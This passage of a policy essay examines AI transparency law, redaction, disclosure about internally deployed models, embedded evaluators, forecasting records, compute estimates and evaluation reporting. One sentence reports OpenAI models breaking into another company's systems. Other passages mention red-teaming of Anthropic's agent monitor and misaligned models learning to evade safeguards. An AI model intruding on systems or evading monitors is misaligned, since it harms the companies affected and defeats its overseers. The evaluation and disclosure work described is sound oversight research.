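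To get permission to leave terms out of a contract it disclosed, a company had to argue that they were commercially important but immaterial to investors. A study by Thompson, Urcan and Yoon, which Fei cites, found that investors did care about at least some of these terms. So even an official who reads the full contract can misjudge what outsiders need.

### What AI laws let developers withhold

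California lets developers redact information without an official's prior approval when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reasons for redacting it allow, and keep the full version for five years. New York allows redactions on similar grounds.

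These state laws protect a trade secret even if the public benefit of disclosing it would outweigh the commercial harm. A secret that would greatly improve outsiders' forecasts gets the same protection as one that wouldn't help them at all. By contrast, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed in 2024, allow a developer to withhold commercial information only if the harm from disclosing it would be disproportionate to the benefit to society.

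Developers may seldom need to redact anything at present, because the American and European rules require them to publish at most a summary of their risk assessments, and they can leave awkward figures out of the summary. This can be worse for outsiders than redaction, because a summary usually gives no sign of what its writer left out. Fei calls redaction a "known unknown", because readers can see that something is missing and roughly what it is.

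The case over AB 2013 may decide how much more disclosure California can require. The law lists twelve topics that a developer's summary of its training data must cover, including where the data came from, how many data points it contains, whether any of it is under copyright and when the developer collected it. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, and published a very general summary the next day. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals". According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the company hadn't alleged that its own datasets were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way.

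xAI appealed, and the federal appeals court for the region, the Ninth Circuit, heard the case on November 18. It had not published a decision by November 28, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports. Developers still have to comply in the meantime, though the summaries that OpenAI and xAI have published describe their data only in broad groups, such as public internet data and data from users.

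Bernal's reasoning could affect safety disclosures too. Courts in the region usually apply the strictest test to laws that require companies to tell the public something, unless the statement counts as commercial speech. Bernal thought AB 2013 probably fell under that exception because it helps people choose between AI products, but still saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win its free-speech claim. The Knight Institute, which works on free speech, supports the law and argues for a more relaxed test in a brief described on its page *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

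A disclosure rule for models that a developer uses only internally would be harder to defend as helping customers, since customers can't buy those models. If xAI wins, legislators may turn to confidential reports to regulators, which would help outsiders less than public disclosure does.

Whatever happens on appeal, regulators could borrow an idea from Bernal's order and require any developer that wants to redact a figure as a trade secret to tell them how a rival could use that particular figure. Most developers could easily do this for a new training method, but they might struggle to do it for the number of attempts a model had at a hacking test.

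### Models that developers use internally

Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, try to work out what developers could safely publish about internal use. They define an internally deployed model as one that does work affecting the developer's own research or infrastructure, such as writing training code or testing other models. It counts even if customers can use it too. They propose fifteen disclosures, which fall into roughly these groups:

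| Disclosure | Possible harm | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| How the model is related to public models | Rivals learn of a new training run early | Tell regulators first and the public after a short delay |
| Scores on a few public benchmarks of AI research and coding | Cost of running the tests | Report after major updates, or every 90 days if sooner |
| Share of internal computing that goes to running these models | Reveals research strategy; rivals may speed up | Publish normalized figures or a summary; otherwise report confidentially |
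| How its abilities differ from those of public models | Little | Describe the differences broadly |
| Tasks it performs | Reveals working methods and new uses | Publish a summary and give details to trusted reviewers |
| How long it works without human steering, and how many changes to training code an expert reviews | Bad publicity, attention from regulators | Same, though some of this harm will remain |
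| Safeguards, how the developer tested them, and scores on tests for misaligned behavior | Attackers or misaligned models learn how to evade them; bad publicity | Publish a redacted account and send details through secure channels |
| Who has access, forbidden uses, staff rules and responses to worrying behavior | Bad publicity; developers may examine themselves less closely | Publish a summary and let reviewers keep their findings confidential |

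Bad publicity shouldn't justify secrecy the way the other harms do, because a developer with weak safeguards ought to worry about its reputation. But a developer that has to publish all unfavorable findings may stop looking for them. Charnock and colleagues therefore accept some confidentiality in exchange for more candid reviews.

Their most useful remedy for forecasters is probably normalized figures, such as growth rates and shares, which don't reveal the underlying amounts. Suppose a developer's total computing doubles in a year while the share it uses for training rises from 25% to 37.5%. If it publishes only the growth rate and the two shares, an outsider can calculate that training compute tripled. Rivals still don't know how much computing the developer has, or what it costs.

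This protection fails if a court filing or an electricity contract later reveals the total for one year, because anyone can then work out all the other amounts. Outsiders also can't use normalized figures to tell which of two developers has more computing power. An industry-wide total wouldn't hide much either, because with only four or five developers, each can subtract its own figure to get the combined total of the others.

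Normalized figures also don't prevent a race, because a rival that learns that another developer's training compute has tripled may expand its own, even without knowing the amount. Charnock and colleagues recommend confidential reports for computing figures that might have this effect, but the information most likely to alarm a rival is often also what would most improve outsiders' forecasts.

The same tension affects their advice on where to start. They pick four disclosures that they think offer large benefits with little burden or risk: what worrying behavior the developer monitors and how it would respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones, what safeguards are in place, and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Only the last is a number, and developers could answer the other three with boilerplate. The list omits the share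 of computing, although Charnock and colleagues say it could help outsiders predict the models' capabilities more accurately.

They acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify these reports, but think developers have little incentive to mislead, partly because a written record can later prove them wrong. That seems too optimistic for internal models, since outsiders can't test them and might not discover a misleading report for years.

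### Reviewers with employee-like access

Tiered disclosure is meant to reduce commercial harm by giving the public a summary while regulators or vetted reviewers see the detail. Its most ambitious version is the embedded assessment, in which independent evaluators work inside a developer with much the same access as its employees. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early trials. In March 2026, someone from the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and another group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into another company's systems. They couldn't query the model involved, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often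 unreliable.

Embedded reviewers may see more commercial secrets than remote ones, sometimes by accident. A developer can supervise them, keep them away from unrelated work, limit what they take out of the building and make them wait before joining a competitor. These precautions guard against leaks to rivals and attackers without withholding information the review covers.

What the public learns depends on what the reviewers have the right to publish. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information on narrow grounds, but not because a finding is unfavorable. The reviewers would say whether the redactions affect their conclusions.

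The first ongoing arrangements come fairly close to this. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would each review an agreed area. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

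Both developers chose their own reviewers and agreed to the terms voluntarily. A reviewer who wants to be invited back has a reason to be tactful, as did the financial analysts who flattered companies to stay on good terms with their managers. AB 1, a California bill introduced on December 7, would reduce this problem by having the state assign the evaluators. Developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development would have to use them, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). The state could also order developers to disclose information about a serious incident. AB 1 has powerful supporters, including the state's attorney general, but it is still a bill. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that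 lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls of compulsory AI audits.

### Why a regulator can learn more while public forecasts stay the same

Suppose a reviewer estimates each year how likely a developer's internal models are to cause a serious incident, and the estimate is equally likely to be 2%, 10% or 30%. All three meet the developer's standard, so the public summary is always "acceptable". An outsider's best forecast is therefore 14% every year, with or without the summary, for an expected Brier score of 0.120. The reviewer's expected score is 0.107, about 12% better.

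The regulator may still use the information to order a developer to fix a weakness, which makes people safer whether or not outsiders can forecast risks. Outsiders could also infer from an emergency order that the regulator had found a serious problem. But when the regulator does nothing, they learn little unless they know how bad a finding would have to be before it acted.

Confidential access could make public forecasts worse. Few people outside the developers can interpret this evidence well, and many of them work for the groups that developers give access to. Once they sign a confidentiality agreement, they may have to stay quiet about topics they used to publish on.

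A regulator could pass on more of what reviewers learn without revealing how a model works. If the summary in the example graded the risk as low, medium or high, outsiders who knew what the grades meant would forecast as accurately as the reviewer. Reviewers could also publish their probabilities for events that people can check within a few months, such as the next model passing a particular hacking test. Outsiders could then score those forecasts and decide how far to trust the reviewers on risks that nobody can check.

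## The record of outside AI forecasts and the value of compute figures

Outsiders have made checkable forecasts about AI for years and have usually underestimated it. More detailed disclosure would fix only some of their mistakes. It would have helped when a forecast failed because a developer kept a figure secret, but forecasters also misread public information, and some results were probably unforeseeable.

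### Forecasts from before ChatGPT

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts predicted threats to humanity and the trends behind them. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. These are the probabilities that participants gave to what actually happened on four tests of AI:

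| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster's forecast of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 32 times the actual amount, and the median expert's was 60 times.

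Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. But both rules use only public figures, so secrecy can't explain why people failed to beat them.

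Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk, which makes it hard to use short-term scores to decide whose forecasts of catastrophe to believe.

Forecasters in other contests from the period made errors in the same direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most, and they continued to underestimate it in the second year, when machine-learning researchers improved. The crowd on another platform, Metaculus, was among the best calibrated.

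In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored 69 questions from a separate Metaculus tournament. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing. If they expected too much computing and too little capability, they must have misjudged how computing leads to capability. Accurate compute figures alone could have made their capability forecasts worse by leading them to expect even less progress.

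### What went wrong in 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to predict where AI would be a year later, and 421 responded. These were the median forecasts:

| Question | Known at the time | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
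| Cybench, hacking puzzles | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters did much better on benchmarks than the 2022 group, but they were forecasting only one year ahead. Some also answered after OpenAI had announced that its o3 model had scored 24% on FrontierMath. Unlike the general public, most had worked on or studied AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, yet they still underestimated revenue by almost half.

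Out-of-date information explains part of the revenue miss. AI Digest gave respondents a baseline of $4.7 billion, which relied on an OpenAI figure from August 2024. By December, the total was about $6.4 billion, according to *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the newer figure gives $19.2 billion. If they had applied the 3.4-fold growth implied by the median forecast, they would have predicted $21.8 billion. On a logarithmic scale, the old figure accounts for between a quarter and a half of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose 4.8-fold.

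Many respondents assumed Cybench was too hard for rapid progress, so they didn't extend the existing trend. Others thought developers would avoid reporting high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. A rule requiring developers to report their scores would have removed that second reason for a low forecast.

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for biological and similar weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

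The weapons forecast was the worst of the three because respondents doubted that a model could give novices meaningful help. They may have been right about the underlying danger, since novices with AI models did no better at laboratory tasks in Active Site's trial than novices without them. But OpenAI's ratings depend partly on how cautiously it interprets its own tests, so to forecast them, outsiders would have needed to know its standard of proof as well as its test scores. Nobody could score a fourth question, about persuasion, because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework in April 2025.

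### The misses of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. In spring 2026 it asked about METR's time horizon, which is the length of the longest software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a human expert.

The record stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on May 8, while the survey was still open. Most of the increase that both groups predicted by the end of the year had therefore occurred within three weeks of the survey's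 opening.

This is the clearest case of a forecasting error that earlier disclosure would have reduced. Anthropic very probably had the model when the survey opened, but most respondents couldn't have known its score. The median expert expected the record to grow 2.3-fold, and the same growth from 3.1 hours would have given a forecast of about seven hours.

Many of the panel's other misses are harder to blame on secrecy. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the panel, scored its forecasts and his own in October in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He recalls predicting in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The best model reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. His end-of-2026 forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive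 programming, was 23%, also well above average. AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

Todd blames two mistakes in reasoning. Progress had sped up in 2024, and many of his forecasts assumed that it would partly slow down again. He also expected scores to rise by adding percentage points, although low scores tend to multiply. If a score has just doubled from 2% to 4%, the next equal step is to 8%, not 6%. More test results might have exposed these mistakes sooner, but the public record already contained enough information to avoid the second.

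No plausible disclosure would have prevented the largest forecasting error. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median estimate was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem.

Not everyone erred in the same direction. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and that their predictions for the next six months mostly came true within six to 18 months. The leaders may have done well because they expected rapid progress, with or without their private data. *AI 2027*, a detailed public scenario of very fast progress, also did fairly well. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress ran at about 65% of the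 pace in their own scenario, and in July they revised that estimate to 75%. At 75%, a change they expected to take a year would take 16 months. Scoring the forecasts that developers must give the European AI Office would be a better test of what insiders know.

### Who publishes training compute

Compute is the obvious candidate for disclosure because developers already know how much they use. The Our World in Data article *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler, Ritchie and Ortiz-Ospina, December 2026) argues that companies should have to publish this figure, on the grounds that nobody can understand what drives AI progress without knowing how much computing goes into new models.

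Very few companies voluntarily publish how much computing they use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 kinds of information, nine of them about computing. Only IBM and the business-software company Writer disclosed how much computing their main model's final training run used, or the total including experiments. Both received full marks on computing, and DeepSeek came third with 44%. The developers thought to use the most computing disclosed the least about it. Google and xAI got 11%, and Anthropic and OpenAI got zero.

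The average overall score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Those scores exaggerate the decline in transparency, because the researchers replaced 55 of the 100 items and made some others stricter. But *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford CRFM, the research center behind the index, also reports that only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. Some earlier disclosures were also missing in 2025. For example, AI21 Labs published a training compute figure of 6 × 10^23 operations in 2024 but gave none in 2025.

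### Estimating a training run from outside

Epoch AI tries to fill the gap with estimates. When a developer hasn't published a figure, one common method starts from the hardware:

$$C = n \times p \times u \times t$$

Here *n* is the number of chips, *p* is the maximum number of operations each chip can perform per second, *u* is utilization (the fraction of that maximum the chips achieve in practice) and *t* is the length of the run in seconds.

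Suppose outsiders know only that a developer trained a model in a data center that draws 160 megawatts. To convert power into chips, they can use a better-known site. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle data center, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and computing power equal to 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is about 1.6 kilowatts per chip, so 160 megawatts would run roughly 100,000 of them. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at a precision that developers often use for training. If the run lasted 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, at 40% utilization, the estimate is

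$$10^5 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times (7.8 \times 10^6) \approx 3.1 \times 10^{26}$$

Every input is uncertain. Suppose the number of chips and the length of the run could each be wrong by a factor of 1.5, and utilization by a factor of 1.3. If these errors are independent, the estimate could be off by a factor of about 1.9, which gives a range from 1.7 × 10^26 to 5.8 × 10^26. If all three errors push the estimate in the same direction, the factor is 2.9. A wrong assumption about the setup can cause a larger error. The developer might have used half the building for something else, or trained with less precise arithmetic, which an H100 performs about twice as fast.

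Outsiders can also estimate training compute when a developer publishes its model's size and the amount of training data. They multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the data, then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10^24 operations to train. This method avoids guessing about buildings and chips, but Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI didn't disclose how much data they used.

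### When a developer reveals a figure

The best check on such estimates would be exact figures that developers published later, but there are hardly any for the largest models. Anthropic came closest in December 2026, when its chief science officer said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*.

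Outsiders who relied on trends would probably have guessed higher. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* estimates that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. The largest known run in that dataset, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. Extending the trend gives a run of more than 2 × 10^27 operations a year later, over twenty times the upper limit for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because "most" may leave out Anthropic's largest models and include several small ones. It also doesn't refute the projection in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) that ten models would exceed 10^26 operations by 2026, since other developers could have trained them.

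Even from this vague disclosure, outsiders learn something they couldn't have worked out reliably. The American state laws set their threshold at 10^26 operations, and an estimate with a twofold error can't show whether a model near that figure is above it. If Anthropic counts computing the way those laws do, most of its models from 2026 are below the threshold, but the laws would still cover Anthropic if it had trained even one model above it.

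The figure also makes it harder to rank developers by compute. Some of the 2026 Claude models are almost certainly more capable than Grok 4, and most used less than a fifth of its training compute. An outsider who knew only how much compute each model used would have wrongly expected Grok 4 to be more capable.

### How much compute says about capability

When one developer trains a series of models in the same way, those that use more computing tend to do better, and fairly predictably. The link is much looser across developers and over time because methods change. A simple way to allow for this is to multiply training compute *C* by the efficiency of the developer's methods, *A*, to get "effective compute":

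$$E = C \times A$$

If better methods let a developer get the same performance from a third of the computing, *A* has tripled.

Suppose a tenfold rise in effective compute takes models from 20% to 50% on some test, along a standard S-shaped (logistic) curve. An outsider expects the next model to score 50%. This table gives the range of scores that they should allow for if they can estimate compute to within a factor of 1.9, as in the example above, and methods to within a factor of three:

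| What the outsider is unsure about | Range of scores |
|---|---|
| Compute only | 41% to 59% |
| Methods only | 34% to 66% |
| Both | 32% to 68% |

Publishing the exact compute would narrow the range only from 32–68% to 34–66%, which would barely justify a law. The gain would be larger if outsiders estimated compute less accurately or knew more about methods.

A series of compute figures would help more than a single one, because outsiders could use it to work out how fast methods are improving. If effective compute has been growing twelvefold a year, that could mean fourfold growth in computing and threefold better methods, or twofold growth in computing and sixfold better methods. Both would produce the same benchmark scores. But if developers run short of money or electricity and computing stops growing, effective compute will grow threefold a year in the first case and sixfold in the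 second. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in training compute to slow, so their forecasts depend on how much of the past growth came from better methods. This is probably the best argument for what Bachler and the other writers at Our World in Data propose.

Some gains in capability don't come from the main training run. When OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering, the best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 24%. An outsider tracking only the size of main training runs would have had little warning. A model's score can also depend on how much computing it uses per question, so a training compute figure needs to be reported with the amount of computing allowed in each test.

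Developers now do a lot of training after the main run, much of it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. Anthropic's chief science officer named this and better algorithms as sources of capability that training compute doesn't capture well. Even at IBM, whose models are small, post-training and its experiments cost $2 million, about as much as the final pre-training run. A figure for "the final training run" could therefore leave out half the relevant spending.

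Efficiency also improves at very uneven rates. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the performance level. This decline reflects cheaper hardware as well as better methods, and it applies to using models, not training them. Still, the range is too wide for outsiders to safely assume one rate of improvement for every skill.

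### Whether a split would predict more than the total

Outsiders can already estimate the total computing power of at least one large developer. OpenAI has disclosed the electric power capacity of its data centers, which *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* converts to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. The article's estimate for Anthropic is less certain, at probably more than a million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025.

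But outsiders can infer little about training from the total. At 40% utilization, 1.7 million H100s would perform about 2 × 10^28 operations in a year. A run the size of Grok 4's would take up 2% of that, or 5% if utilization were half as high. OpenAI could train a model ten times larger without changing its total. Publishing a more exact total would therefore add little, much like giving stock analysts a revenue split they had already worked out. Disclosing the share used for training would give outsiders new information.

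The few cost breakdowns that companies have published differ too much for outsiders to guess the rest. Wan and colleagues quote IBM's estimate that its Granite model cost $10 million, including $4 million for data and $2 million for the final pre-training run. Writer put the cost of its model at $7–8 million, including about $6 million for computing and $1.5 million for research and development. The final run therefore took about 20% of the budget at IBM and 80% at Writer. Someone who applied Writer's ratio to the cost of IBM's final run would have estimated a total of $2.5 million, a quarter of IBM's figure. Both companies train models far smaller than the largest ones, so their ratios can't simply be applied to OpenAI or Google.

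Parts of total computing capacity can also grow at different speeds. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. A forecaster who used the total to predict how much work agents could do would have underestimated it by more than 40%.

Each part should help with different forecasts. Training compute is most relevant to the next model's abilities. Compute for customers is more relevant to revenue, which outsiders have repeatedly underestimated, and to how often misuse or accidents occur, since heavier use creates more opportunities for both. Compute for internal research might give early warning of better methods, which are the largest source of uncertainty in the example above. This link is the most speculative, because a developer can use a lot of compute on experiments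 that fail.

Nobody has tested whether forecasters do better with such a split than with the total. On the existing evidence, though, the split looks more useful than a precise total, and developers could limit the commercial harm by publishing shares and growth rates instead of amounts. The definition of training would need the most care, and should include reinforcement learning and the compute older models use to generate training data. Otherwise, a developer could report flat training compute for years while moving more and more of the work outside the main run.

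## What published evaluation results let outsiders predict

Evaluations measure ability directly, whereas training compute is an input whose link with ability weakens whenever developers improve their methods. Developers already publish many evaluation results in system cards. A card for a frontier model usually reports scores on standard benchmarks, tests of how the model behaves, tests of dangerous abilities such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and the developer's own assessment of the risk. How well outsiders can forecast from a card depends largely on how the developer describes the tests.

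### What outsiders need besides the score

Suppose a model solves a hacking task in 20% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, it will solve the task at least once in ten tries 89% of the time, and a developer could truthfully report either figure. The 20% figure is a better guide if a failed attempt gets the attacker caught, and the 89% figure is better if the attacker can keep trying. Outsiders who see "89%" without the number of attempts may apply it to an attacker who gets only one.

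Results also depend on the tools a model has and on how hard testers work to draw out its ability. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares two software setups on the same tasks. The task length at which OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded half the time was 9.2 minutes in one setup and 6.0 minutes in the other. A higher effort setting does not always raise a model's score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 first listed "max effort" as the setting at which Fable 5 did best on one test. Its changelog shows that Anthropic corrected this to "high effort" two days after publication.

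Human scores on the same test help outsiders interpret an AI's score, but many tests lack them. METR (2026) found that most good benchmarks of AI research either report no human score or report only what people achieve in 8 or 40 hours. Outsiders can't tell from such a benchmark whether an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps) would match a researcher who had three months.

Developers should also report uncertainty, and results for each task can reduce it. Suppose one model passes 14 of 40 tests and its successor passes 20. The scores are 35% and 50%, but chance could move each by 15 points. If the successor passed the same 14 tests and six more, luck is unlikely to explain the gain, because six differences between equally good models would all favor the same model only about 3% of the time. If it instead passed 13 tests that the old model failed, and failed 7 that the old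 model passed, equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 26% of the time. An outsider who sees only the totals can't tell which of these happened.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. A model report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for each it partly satisfies, and zero otherwise. The standard's three lead authors chose the criteria by looking for common shortcomings in recent reports and judging which details were most useful for interpreting the evidence. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) then compared three frontier model reports from spring 2025 with the standard. These reports predate STREAM, so they are a fair baseline for checking whether later ones are clearer. Like the ratings of safety frameworks, a STREAM score measures what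 a developer wrote down and doesn't measure how well anyone forecast from it.

### What a breakdown changes

A developer can also report how well its models do real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

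| Tasks | Period | Completed without help |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | March | 23% |
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | October | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | March | 13% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August 1 to October 18 | 79% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | August 1 to October 18 | 25% |

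OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, which makes the doubling from 23% to 46% harder for outsiders to extrapolate. Suppose agents always succeed at 70% of monitoring tasks and 15% of coding tasks. If monitoring grows from 15% of the tasks to 56%, overall success rises from 23% to 46% although the agents haven't improved. A change in the mix probably isn't the main explanation, because models have also improved quickly on tests where METR chooses the tasks. But outsiders could check by holding the mix constant if they had success rates by type of task for both March and October.

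The breakdown by task type doesn't change every forecast. If a team spends equal time on monitoring and on serving code, agents' average success rate is 52%, so they take over about 52% of the work whether they are equally good at both or much better at one.

Breaking down the average success rate by task type changes the forecast of whether agents can do a whole job alone. For a job with one monitoring task and one code task, someone who knew only the 52% average would put the chance at 27% (0.52 × 0.52), while someone who knew the separate rates, 79% for monitoring and 25% for code, would put it at 20% (0.79 × 0.25). The breakdown also changes the forecast of future success, because agents have little room left to improve at monitoring. If the odds of success quadruple for every task, someone who knew only the average would predict 81% success, while someone who knew the separate rates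 would predict 94% for monitoring and 57% for code, or 75% overall. The breakdown is most useful for predicting which jobs will still need people.

Published evaluation results hardly change forecasts of catastrophe. Experts have estimated how particular AI scores on virology and hacking tests would affect the risk of an epidemic or a cyberattack, but nobody has a comparable estimate for a rise in the share of research tasks that AI agents complete.

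Outsiders also can't use OpenAI's 46% figure to compare its agents with Anthropic's. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that Anthropic uses a different measure, by which Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic counts Claude as leading when it completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and weights tasks by the human time they would take.

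When developers' models are scored on the same tests, their ranking on one skill can differ from their overall ranking. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports scores on an index that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but lost to it on software engineering, 164 to 167. Anyone using the overall scores to predict which company's models would first take over programming work would have drawn the wrong conclusion. In the Google DeepMind paper *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue for measuring this unevenness in models' abilities for similar reasons.

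### Forecasts from the length of tasks

METR's time horizon has become one of the most popular starting points for AI forecasts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR fits a logistic curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. One way to write the curve is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *p(t)* is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a human *t* hours, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours and *β* is 1, the model completes half of 12-hour tasks, a third of 24-hour tasks and 80% of three-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore three hours.

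The result depends on the tasks. In January 2026, METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, and its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214 although the model was the same. The estimated trend also changed:

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Implied yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 4.6-fold (old), 6.9-fold (new) |
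| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10-fold (old), 17-fold (new) |

An outsider could use METR's data to defend a forecast of anything from fivefold to seventeenfold growth in a year. Because METR publishes the data behind its estimates, others can at least see why the forecasts differ.

Forecasts based on time horizons have erred in both directions. Greenblatt (2025) writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* of having seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached about 2.3 hours on the task set METR then used.

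The next forecast was too low. On January 14, 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year and gave a 60% chance that it would be between about 15 and 40 hours. The best model's horizon was then about five hours. By March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative.

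METR published its latest results on November 20. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week means 40 hours, that is at the top of Cotra's range and about 1.7 times the central forecast. The comparison is rough because METR has changed the tasks again. Cotra started from the long-run trend, which implied slightly less than 20 hours. Extending the faster trend since 2024 on the old tasks would have given about 50 hours. The horizon data were therefore useful, but forecasters had to decide how much history to use.

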